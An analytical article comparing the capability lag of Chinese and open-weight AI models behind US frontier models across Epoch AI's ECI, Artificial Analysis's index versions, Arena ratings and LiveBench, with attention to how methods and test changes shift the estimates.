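Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model in the May data, but its lag at launch depends heavily on the method. In the September data, it scored above GPT-5 Pro (150.3) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.1). Under the strict rule, its lag therefore starts on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and comes to 5.1 months.

Applying the 5 per cent rule exactly requires the paired samples, but the September intervals allow a rough estimate. If the errors in the scores are independent and close to normally distributed, Kimi K2.6 would beat Gemini 3 Pro in about 8 per cent of samples and GPT-5.2 Pro in fewer than 1 per cent. K2.6 is then level with Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record until 11 December, and the lag is 4.3 months. The 8 per cent share is close to the threshold, and it could fall below 5 per cent if the two models' errors tend to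 move together. Both rules would then give 5.1 months. The May samples were more widely spread and could have put K2.6 level with GPT-5.2 Pro as well, for a lag of 2.5 months.

A third method estimates the lag in months by dividing the score gap by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year, while a trend fitted from April 2024 gives about 15. On 20 April the top score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, and the gap was about 7.6 points, or 6.0 to 6.5 months.

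| Method | Kimi K2.6's lag on 20 April 2026 (months) |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent rule, estimated from the September intervals | 4.3 |
| Strict rule, from the last day before Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 |
| Strict rule, from the release of GPT-5 Pro | 6.4 |
| Score gap divided by 14 to 15 points a year | 6.0–6.5 |
| Date at which Epoch AI's trend line passed 151.0 | 7.6 |

The conversion is quick and needs no matching rule, but its result changes with every US launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 and raised the record to 161.7. That made the gap 10.7 points and the converted lag 8.6 to 9.2 months. A converted figure estimates how long it would take to reach the current record at the frontier's usual rate of progress, so it shouldn't go into the same series as a lag measured from past releases.

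Epoch AI's trend line rises smoothly through the US records, so it avoids the jumps. It reached 151.0 at the end of August 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 behind by 7.6 months. But the line describes an average pace, and the real frontier can be above or below it on a given day.

The two methods also give different results for Epoch AI's own averages for January to May. At 14 to 15 points a year, an eight-point gap is a lag of 6.4 to 6.9 months, but Epoch AI reports four months for the same models.

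### Scores that change after the release

All these calculations depend on the edition of the scores used. Revisions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 144.6 points to about 146.5 and lowered the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the record-holder at V3.2's launch, by about a point. The table shows how these revisions changed V3.2's lag on its launch day, 1 December 2025.

| Method | Earlier scores (months) | September 2026 scores (months) |
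|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, from the last day before o3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| One-point tolerance, from the matched model's release | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Score gap at 14 points a year | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The strict lag stays the same because V3.2 ranked between o3 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on both sets of scores. The converted lag falls by more than two months, since it changes with every point that either model gains or loses.

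Under the strict rule, the same model's lag can differ by several months between editions of the index. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data and 140.6 in its September 2026 data. With the first score, it had not caught up with o1-mini, and its lag at launch was ten months. With the second, it had passed o1-mini but not o1, and the lag was 6.8 months (calculated). Scores for several US models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, also rose, so the revision wasn't specific to Chinese developers.

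### Why the gap may be larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons its four-month estimate may be too low. The first is that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so the index can miss them. The second is the tuning to public benchmarks mentioned earlier, which may be why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has estimated the size of the second effect. He found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. His analysis predates GLM-5.2. The public figure is close to Epoch AI's range, which is a reason to take the private figure seriously. But his tests are different from Epoch AI's, so the extra four months can't simply be added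 to an ECI lag.

The lag also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity and scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Barry measured only cybersecurity and compared GLM-5.3 with the history of the closed frontier, but some press coverage has reported the result as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The general index had no score for GLM-5.3 on 1 September.

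Barry's scale, the Cyber ECI, applies a modified version of the ECI method to cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks when it used the scale to assess Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most of them test whether a model can build a working exploit for a known weakness. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend. A backward-looking lag doesn't immediately reflect such a jump, so the estimate of six to seven months may understate how far ahead the best closed models were at cybersecurity.

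Whether a model counts as open can also depend on the date. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so for a time people could use the model but not download it.

A later estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, it put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 177 days go back to 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so Raschka seems to count from the matched model's release to the day of the reading. This normally produces a longer lag than Epoch AI's May method. Raschka's 93 days are still fewer than Epoch AI's four months, but the two estimates don't share an index and matching rule, so they can't show that the lag shrank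 between May and December.

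## Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis estimated in mid-2025 that the US led by less than three months. The best Chinese model was then about two points behind on the company's Intelligence Index. By late November 2026 the gap was 18 points. Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times in between, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The new tests explain part of the growth, but new US models explain more. The lag in months didn't grow in the same way. Most of the Chinese releases whose lag can be measured on the index matched a US score that was one to three months old.

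### How a model gets its score

Epoch AI infers a model's capability from whatever tests the model has taken. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and takes a weighted average of the scores. Ten more points on a test with a 15 per cent weight therefore add 1.5 points to the index. According to its published methodology, all models get the same instructions, with no worked examples, and reasoning models may write answers up to the maximum length their developer allows. Artificial Analysis counts only the first attempt on most tests, and averages the attempts when it repeats a test.

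The version in use since November 2026, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and weights | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) | Produce files for long business projects, operate office software, answer questions about long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | Change existing software, complete jobs in a command line |
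| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 (10%) | Do scientific computing, solve physics research problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | Recall facts without inventing them, answer very hard academic questions |

Most of these tests have a right answer or a program that checks the result, but AA-Briefcase depends more on judgement. A model works through up to 500 steps per task without internet access. Language models then grade its files against a checklist and compare them with other models' files. The results become an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth five percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index (calculated).

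All the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce the bias that a judge may have towards its own family of models. That should make comparisons between US companies fairer, but the panel has no Chinese model, so any remaining favouritism puts Chinese models at a disadvantage. The effect on the index is limited because AA-Briefcase carries 15 per cent of the weight. The index is also almost entirely in English, so it can't measure any advantage Chinese models may have in Chinese-language tasks.

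### From exam questions to office work

In mid-2025 the index consisted of seven academic tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice exams, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, AIME and MATH-500 consist of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench and SciCode require writing short programs. None of the seven required a model to use software tools. Since then, Artificial Analysis has moved most of the weight to agentic tests, in which a model uses such tools over many steps.

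| Version | In use | Number of tests | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11 Feb–4 Aug 2025 | 7 | The academic set |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 5 Aug–1 Sep 2025 | 7, then 8 | Added tests of following instructions and reading long documents; dropped MATH-500 |
| 3.0 | 2 Sep–Dec 2025 | 10 | Added two agentic tests |
| 4.0 | Jan–Jun 2026 | 10 | Added office work, factual recall and physics; dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME |
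| 4.1 | Jun–Sep 2026 | 9 | Replaced three tests with harder ones; dropped the instruction test, IFBench |
| 4.2 | Sep 2026 | 10 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | Sep–Oct 2026 | 10 | Made the command-line test harder; added AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | From Oct 2026 | 9 | Added FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond; dropped four tests |

Each change to the index resets its scale, so the top score can fall without any model getting worse. When version 4.0 replaced 3.0, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

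Launch-day scores from the summer of 2025 are particularly hard to compare because the index changed versions. It was on version 2.0 when Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and on version 2.2 when DeepSeek released V3.1 six weeks later. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 around the time of the change. Comparing the three models requires scores that Artificial Analysis computed later, using a single version of the index.

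### The claim of less than three months

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a report on China for the second quarter, reported that the US lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. The gap was as narrow as it had ever been. The leading Chinese model was DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May, and the leading US model was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April.

DeepSeek's model scored 68, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70, and o3 scored at least that. Artificial Analysis didn't state a matching rule, but the dates support its claim. At launch, DeepSeek's model was 2.1 months behind the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, and 1.4 months behind o3 (both calculated).

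That figure also dates from the day DeepSeek launched its May update, which scored 68. A day earlier, the best Chinese score was 62, from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Chinese models were improving quickly on these tests. DeepSeek's scores had risen from 46 for V3 in December 2024 to 60 for R1 in January, before the May update reached 68. The comparison's other figure, "more than a year", is less certain because Artificial Analysis estimated some of the scores in its chart from companies' claims.

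On Epoch AI's index, the same DeepSeek model, R1-0528, was 5.3 months behind on the same day, because it matched only o1. Much of the disagreement between the two trackers in mid-2025 therefore comes from their use of different tests. Four of Artificial Analysis's seven tests were exams or mathematics problems of a familiar type, and R1-0528 did about as well as Google's best model across all seven. On Epoch AI's larger collection, it was more than two points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

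### The second half of 2025

For its year-end report, Artificial Analysis rescored the year's models on version 4.0. It concluded that closed models still led and that the gap between them and open-weight models had stayed steady in 2025. It marked o3, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December as the closed leaders, and R1-0528, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November as the open-weight leaders. It did not mark Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.1 as leaders.

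On this index, unlike on Epoch AI's, an American model was the top open-weight model for part of the autumn, so this is not quite a steady gap between China and the United States.

The year-end report doesn't give the scores behind its chart, but the order of the models sets a minimum for the lag. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked above Kimi K2 Thinking and came out 91 days earlier. The lag on 6 November was therefore at least 3.0 months, and longer if an older US model had also reached Kimi's score.

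Aigazine, a minor news site, reported that in December Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0 of the index and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. It put DeepSeek-V3.2 in the mid-60s, close to xAI's Grok 4. If those two were level, DeepSeek was almost five months behind at launch, because xAI had released Grok 4 in July. That would be the longest launch-day lag in any of the index's readings, and it would be consistent with Epoch AI's scores, which show the gap widening in the same months. I would not put much weight on it, though, because "mid-60s" is only a rough score.

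### Two to three months behind in spring 2026

From February 2026, there are enough published scores to date when Chinese models matched US ones. The lag here is counted from the release of the first US model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model on the same version of the index.

Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February, and it scored 50 on the index. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a score of 51 for GPT-5.2, which was released two months before GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, and the new Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.

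Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April with a score of 54. The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored about 57 at the time, so Kimi was about three points behind. The first US model to score at least 54 was Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60 days earlier, so the lag was 2.0 months. If Opus 4.6, which scored one point below Kimi, counted as a match, the lag would be 2.4 months. On Epoch AI's index, a similar rule gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of about five months.

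Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the score gap doubled to six points. Artificial Analysis nevertheless wrote on 30 April that Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models, at one-sixth to half the price.

The strongest Chinese model of the spring was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model released on 19 May. It scored 56.6 points, against 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the copy of the leaderboard in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), so it was 2.9 months behind at launch (calculated).

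### The same models on new tests

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 and rescored existing models, so readers can separate the effect of the new tests from that of new releases. The table compares scores from the last days of version 4.0 with those in the version 4.1 announcement. Kimi K2.6's older score is from April, and Claude Fable 5's comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

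| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

The last four models, all Chinese, lost about ten points on average, while the top three lost about five. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over M3, a model from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, grew from 6.7 points to 12, although neither company released anything.

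But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as much as the Chinese models did. Version 4.1 put half its weight on three agentic tests, all in new and harder editions, which favoured the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI over all others. The revision widened DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap to those two companies' models but narrowed its gap to Google's from nearly six points to two.

The gap in June also depends on which US model is counted. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, but it was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published the new scores a week later. The best Chinese open-weight models were 16 points behind Fable 5 and 12 behind Opus 4.8, the best model then available.

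### Why Artificial Analysis replaces tests

A test stops being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. If one model scores 96 per cent and another 94, the test can't measure how much better the first one is. This also distorts the lag, because US models released months apart get nearly the same score, and a small improvement takes a Chinese model past several of them at once. An index that kept its old tests would show China catching up even if the real gap stayed the same.

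Artificial Analysis said it dropped IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September because they were saturated. A harder test can reveal larger gaps between models. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 42 Elo points on the old edition of GDPval-AA, an office-work test, and by 180 on the revised edition, which allowed more steps and used a panel of judges.

The other reason is to keep developers from training on the questions. Version 4.2 doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40 per cent, and version 4.3 raised it to 45. If Chinese developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, as Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers do, this change would lower their scores and make the comparison more accurate. The results so far are mixed. GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-6 Astra by less on AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks are private, than on the index as a whole, scoring 62.2 per cent against 68.5.

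Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then released versions 4.2 and 4.3 within days of each other. Someone who records the headline scores every month will see drops and widening gaps caused by the version changes. Taking every score from one version, as the company did in its year-end report, avoids this problem, but few press accounts of the gap name the version they use.

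### How much of the autumn widening comes from the tests?

In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score on version 4.1 of the index, at 61, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Kimi K3 scored about 57, or about four points lower. Artificial Analysis described Kimi K3's score as within three points of Fable 5's.

By early September the gap was nine points. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led version 4.3 of the index with 53. The best Chinese models were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both at 44 in The Code's copy of the announcement. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42, Qwen3.8 40 and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.

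OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a day before the announcement of version 4.2, so its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is the better model to follow across versions. The older scores for the last two models in the table come from Willison (2026) and postdate 4.1.1, a small August update. Artificial Analysis found that this update changed most models' scores by less than a point.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change (calculated) |
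|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | about 57 | 44 | −13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

Kimi K3's score fell one to three points more than those of the leading US models. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 grew from four points to seven. The change in tests therefore explains about three of the five points added to the US lead between July and September, and the arrival of Fable 5.1 and Astra explains the other two. Rounding could shift this split by a point.

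DeepSeek's 17-point fall is more difficult to attribute to harder tests lowering scores generally. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper US model that scored almost the same in August, lost 14 points.

A single test can substantially affect the gap between two models' scores. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on version 4.2 of the index and by six on version 4.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of two tests added in version 4.3, Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points. At a 10 per cent weight, that result accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead (calculated).

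Version 5.0 then changed the ranking of the US models. Google DeepMind published a table of scores on that version with GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 49. The two had been tied a few weeks earlier. China's distance from the early September frontier therefore differs by eight points depending on which of the two models is used to represent that frontier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October, scored 47 points. The highest US score that day was 58, by Claude Opus 5.5, which put the gap at 11 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59 a few days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In late November Kimi K3.1 Pro still had 47, so the gap had grown to 18 points.

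| Period in 2026 | Score gap (points) | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late July to early September | 4 to 9 | About three points from the tests, two from new US models |
| Early September to 24 October | 9 to 11 | New tests and new models on both sides |
| 24 October to late November | 11 to 18 | New US models |

Of the 14 points added to the gap since July, at least nine came from US releases. During the last step, the only change to the tests was that Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test. The two points added in the middle step can't be split between test changes and model releases, because version 5.0 could have widened the gap by much more while Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed it. The changed tests therefore explain some of the autumn widening but not most of the jump to 18 points.

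### Eighteen points in months

US models had passed 47 only recently, despite the 18-point gap. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, scored 49 on version 5.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore at least 1.7 months behind at launch and nearly three months behind in late November.

Those figures are minimums. On version 4.3, Opus 5 scored only two points below Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 scored three points below it. If Opus 5 also reached 47 on the new tests, Kimi's lag at launch was about three months. If Fable 5 did too, the lag was 4.5 months. The table compares this reading with the earlier ones, and all lags in it are calculated.

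| Chinese model | Released | Version | Score | First US model known to have matched or beaten it | Lag at launch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 2.0 | 68 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 4.0 | – | GPT-5 | at least 3.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 4.0 | 50 | GPT-5.2 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4.0 | 54 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 4.0 | 56.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 |
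| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 4.1 | about 57 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 Oct 2026 | 5.0 | 47 | Claude Fable 5.1 | at least 1.7 |

The gap in points and the lag in months diverge because US scores rose so quickly in the autumn. Anthropic's best score went from 58 in September to 65 in November, and a backward-looking lag doesn't count that increase.

Moonshot reported that Kimi beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is consistent with Kimi's lower place on the index. The test has a 10 per cent weight, so that lead amounts to 0.75 points on the index. Astra is ten points ahead overall, so it must be well ahead on the other tests.

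## Percentage gaps from user votes and LiveBench

Two widely quoted estimates from 2026 put Chinese models about 3 per cent behind US models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March and called it "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put it at 3 per cent in October. Stanford's figure is a percentage of a rating built from users' votes and Bloomberg's is a percentage of a test score, so neither gives the gap in months. Based on release dates, the best Chinese model in Stanford's data was about four months behind in March (calculated). Converting Bloomberg's figure to months would require older US scores on the same questions.

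### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where anyone can type in a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and Arena combines the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the standard chess formula, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, and a tie counts as half a win. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, but it compares a model with another model instead of a benchmark. Models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64 per cent, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91 per cent.

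Arena infers models' ratings from users' votes. If users prefer model A to model B in 64 per cent of votes, the ratings that fit best are 100 points apart. If they also prefer B to C in 64 per cent, A's rating would be 200 points above C's, and A would be expected to win 76 per cent of votes between them, even if nobody has compared the two. Real votes are never this consistent, so Arena publishes the ratings that best fit all the votes.

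### What 39 points means

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Putting the 39-point difference into the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.80), or 0.56, so users should prefer Claude's answer in 56 per cent of blind comparisons between the two.

Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap is the 39-point difference in ratings divided by 1,464. But the formula that predicts votes uses only the difference between two ratings, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and the percentage depends on it. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent, though Claude's predicted share of the votes would remain 56 per cent in both cases.

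Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, as 3.4 per cent in one place and 3.3 per cent in another. The figures differ because the first is the gap divided by GLM-5's rating and the second is the gap divided by Claude's.

The table converts the gaps into win rates, which don't depend on the zero point. The Chinese rating for May 2023 comes from Fortune (2026).

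| Date | Higher-rated model | Lower-rated model | Gap (points) | Gap as a percentage | Expected win rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US against Chinese** | | | | | |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (1,322) | Best Chinese model (under 1,000) | over 300 | – | over 85% |
| Feb 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
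| **Closed against open-weight** | | | | | |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (1,322) | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Aug 2024 | Best closed model | Llama 3.1-405B | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | GLM-5 (1,454) | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

Stanford HAI describes the gap as "effectively closed", which is a fair description compared with 2023, when users would have chosen GPT-4 over the best Chinese model more than five times out of six. It fits the later period less well, because the gap grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford HAI also writes that DeepSeek briefly matched and surpassed the top US systems in early 2025, but its ratings for that February put DeepSeek-R1 just behind o1.

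Its chart of ratings by company also needs some care because it omits ByteDance and Z.ai, which both had better models than Alibaba. The two Chinese companies shown near the top are Alibaba, with 1,449, and DeepSeek, with 1,424. The gap based on that chart would be 54 points.

Press reports have made the comparison harder to follow by mixing scales. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) described the gap as falling from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 per cent. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores, but the 2.7 per cent, from March 2026, is a fraction of an Arena rating, so the two cannot be compared directly. According to crypto.news (2026), the tests included MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The gaps on those three had already shrunk to between 0.3 and 3.7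 percentage points by the end of 2024.

### The Arena gap in months

A model's rating can be converted into a lag using the release dates of US models with similar ratings. Stanford HAI's list of the top 15 models on Arena in early 2026 includes ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, so it must also include every US model with a higher rating. The oldest US model on the list is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days later. US models therefore first reached Dola-Seed's level in about mid-November, which puts ByteDance four months behind in mid-March (calculated). The lag was shorter on the day ByteDance released the model.

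Four months is well below the lag on Epoch AI's ECI, where the best Chinese model in mid-March, Kimi K2.5, trailed by a little over seven months under the strict rule (calculated). Both lags start from the first US model to do better, so the matching rule doesn't explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from the two scales measuring different things.

The contrast is similar for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released R1 34 days after OpenAI released o1, so R1 was at least 1.1 months behind on Arena at launch, compared with 4.3 months on the ECI.

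The four-month figure is approximate. The top 15 models were only about 46 points apart, and many of their confidence intervals overlapped, so an error of a few points in Dola-Seed's rating could move it past several models. Most of the nearby US models came out between November and February, though, so a slightly higher rating would probably shorten the lag by only weeks. A lower rating could bring older US models from outside the list into the comparison and lengthen the lag by more.

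### What users can judge

Arena measures which answers people like. This is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for ordinary questions, because its customers might hardly notice a 56–44 preference. But a vote can only reflect differences the voter sees. If both models write a good email, the vote depends on tone and layout, even if one model is better at difficult physics problems. A platform full of easy requests would show small gaps between models that differ a lot on hard ones. Rankings can also change with the task. Kimi K3, for example, took first place in front-end coding in July 2026.

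People also tend to favour long answers and certain styles. Stanford HAI used ratings with Arena's style control switched on, which adjusts for length and formatting but can't remove every such preference. Singh and colleagues (2025), whose criticism Stanford HAI cites, point out that developers who can test several variants of a model privately can publish the one voters like best, and that those with more Arena data can tune their models to it. Both practices make the ratings a less reliable measure of general ability. The criticism doesn't show whether US or Chinese models gain more from them.

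### What LiveBench tests

Every LiveBench question has a known correct answer, and a program marks the responses, so the scores don't depend on user votes. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, set out to build a test that developers couldn't easily train on and that didn't need a human or a language model as a judge.

The original version of LiveBench had about 1,000 questions in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Models solve problems from recent mathematics competitions, complete half-written programs, and work out who likes which food from a list of clues. They also correct typing errors without changing anything else, put the shuffled sentences of a film's plot back in order, and convert tables from one format to another. Each category score is the average of its task scores, and the overall score is the average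 of the category scores. By May 2026 LiveBench had seven categories and 21 sets of questions, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance.

White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test in about six months, and to keep each new batch private for a month. The first two updates hardly affected the ranking (the correlation between successive versions was above 0.997), and average scores fell by about 1.2 per cent. Updates this small are unlikely to change the gap between two models much.

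Epoch AI notes that scores are comparable within a LiveBench release because each release has a fixed set of tasks. A series that runs for most of a year may cover several releases. AIgazine reported that LiveBench completely overhauled its methodology over the 2025 holidays. At the planned rate, LiveBench would have replaced five-sixths of its questions between May and October 2026 (calculated).

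### From 15 per cent to 3

Bloomberg Intelligence measures how far the best Chinese score on LiveBench is below the best US score. The gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the 12 months before June 2026, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The gap was about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, when two Chinese models were among the leaders.

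The October figure followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, the highest rank for any Chinese model since R1, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

A LiveBench score has a meaningful zero, where a model gets nothing right, so percentage gaps make more sense for LiveBench scores than for Arena ratings. But the percentage gap still depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose one model scores 50 per cent on a test and a better one scores 60, which puts the weaker model 17 per cent behind. On an easier test where the weaker model scores 90, the S-shaped curve used by Arena and the ECI would put the better one at about 93, so the gap between the same two models would be 3 per cent.

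LiveBench has moved in this direction. White and colleagues aimed for questions that the top models would get right 30 to 70 per cent of the time, and in late 2024 the best overall score was 64.7. The leading score in October 2026 was well above that range. Some parts of the test had less room for improvement even before then. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.5 in mathematics on the revised version, so a later model with a perfect mathematics score could gain at most 0.8 points on it overall from that category, assuming seven equally weighted categories (calculated).

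Rising scores account for about four of the 12 percentage points by which Bloomberg found the gap had narrowed, calculated on the assumption that LiveBench behaves like a single test with an S-shaped curve. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the start of the year with 76.2, so a Chinese model 15 per cent behind would have scored about 65. If the two countries had stayed equally far apart on the curve while the best US score rose to 83.4, the gap would have shrunk to 11 per cent, but Bloomberg found 3 per cent. Chinese models probably did gain ground on these questions, unless a change in the test or a missing US model accounts for the rest of the narrowing.

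The gap looks much larger on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a much harder test in which AI agents do tax work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.2 per cent, while the best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, scored 1.6 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 1.2 per cent. By Bloomberg's method, China is 83 per cent behind, but GPT-6 Astra, a US model that scored 4.8 per cent, is also 48 per cent behind Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences in score produce large percentage gaps when all the scores are close to zero, and Surge AI is a commercial supplier testing models on its own benchmark. The 83 per cent figure is therefore no better than LiveBench's 3 per cent as a general measure of the gap.

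### Were the best US models on the list?

Bloomberg's gap depends on which models it compared. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, before Bloomberg Intelligence published its October figure. The Business Times gives Anthropic's best score without naming the model, and gives no score for Astra. If the comparison omitted a stronger US model that would have scored 86, the gap would have been 5.7 per cent, twice the published one (calculated).

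LiveBench seems to add major models fairly quickly. The ranking that AIgazine reported around the start of 2026 included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in December. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also appeared on the list the month it was released. But White and colleagues planned to keep only 40 to 50 models, with about two versions from each family, to limit the cost of testing. *Position* counted 58 models on the list in May 2026. A high rank is good evidence of how a model compares with others on the list, but not with models that were left out.

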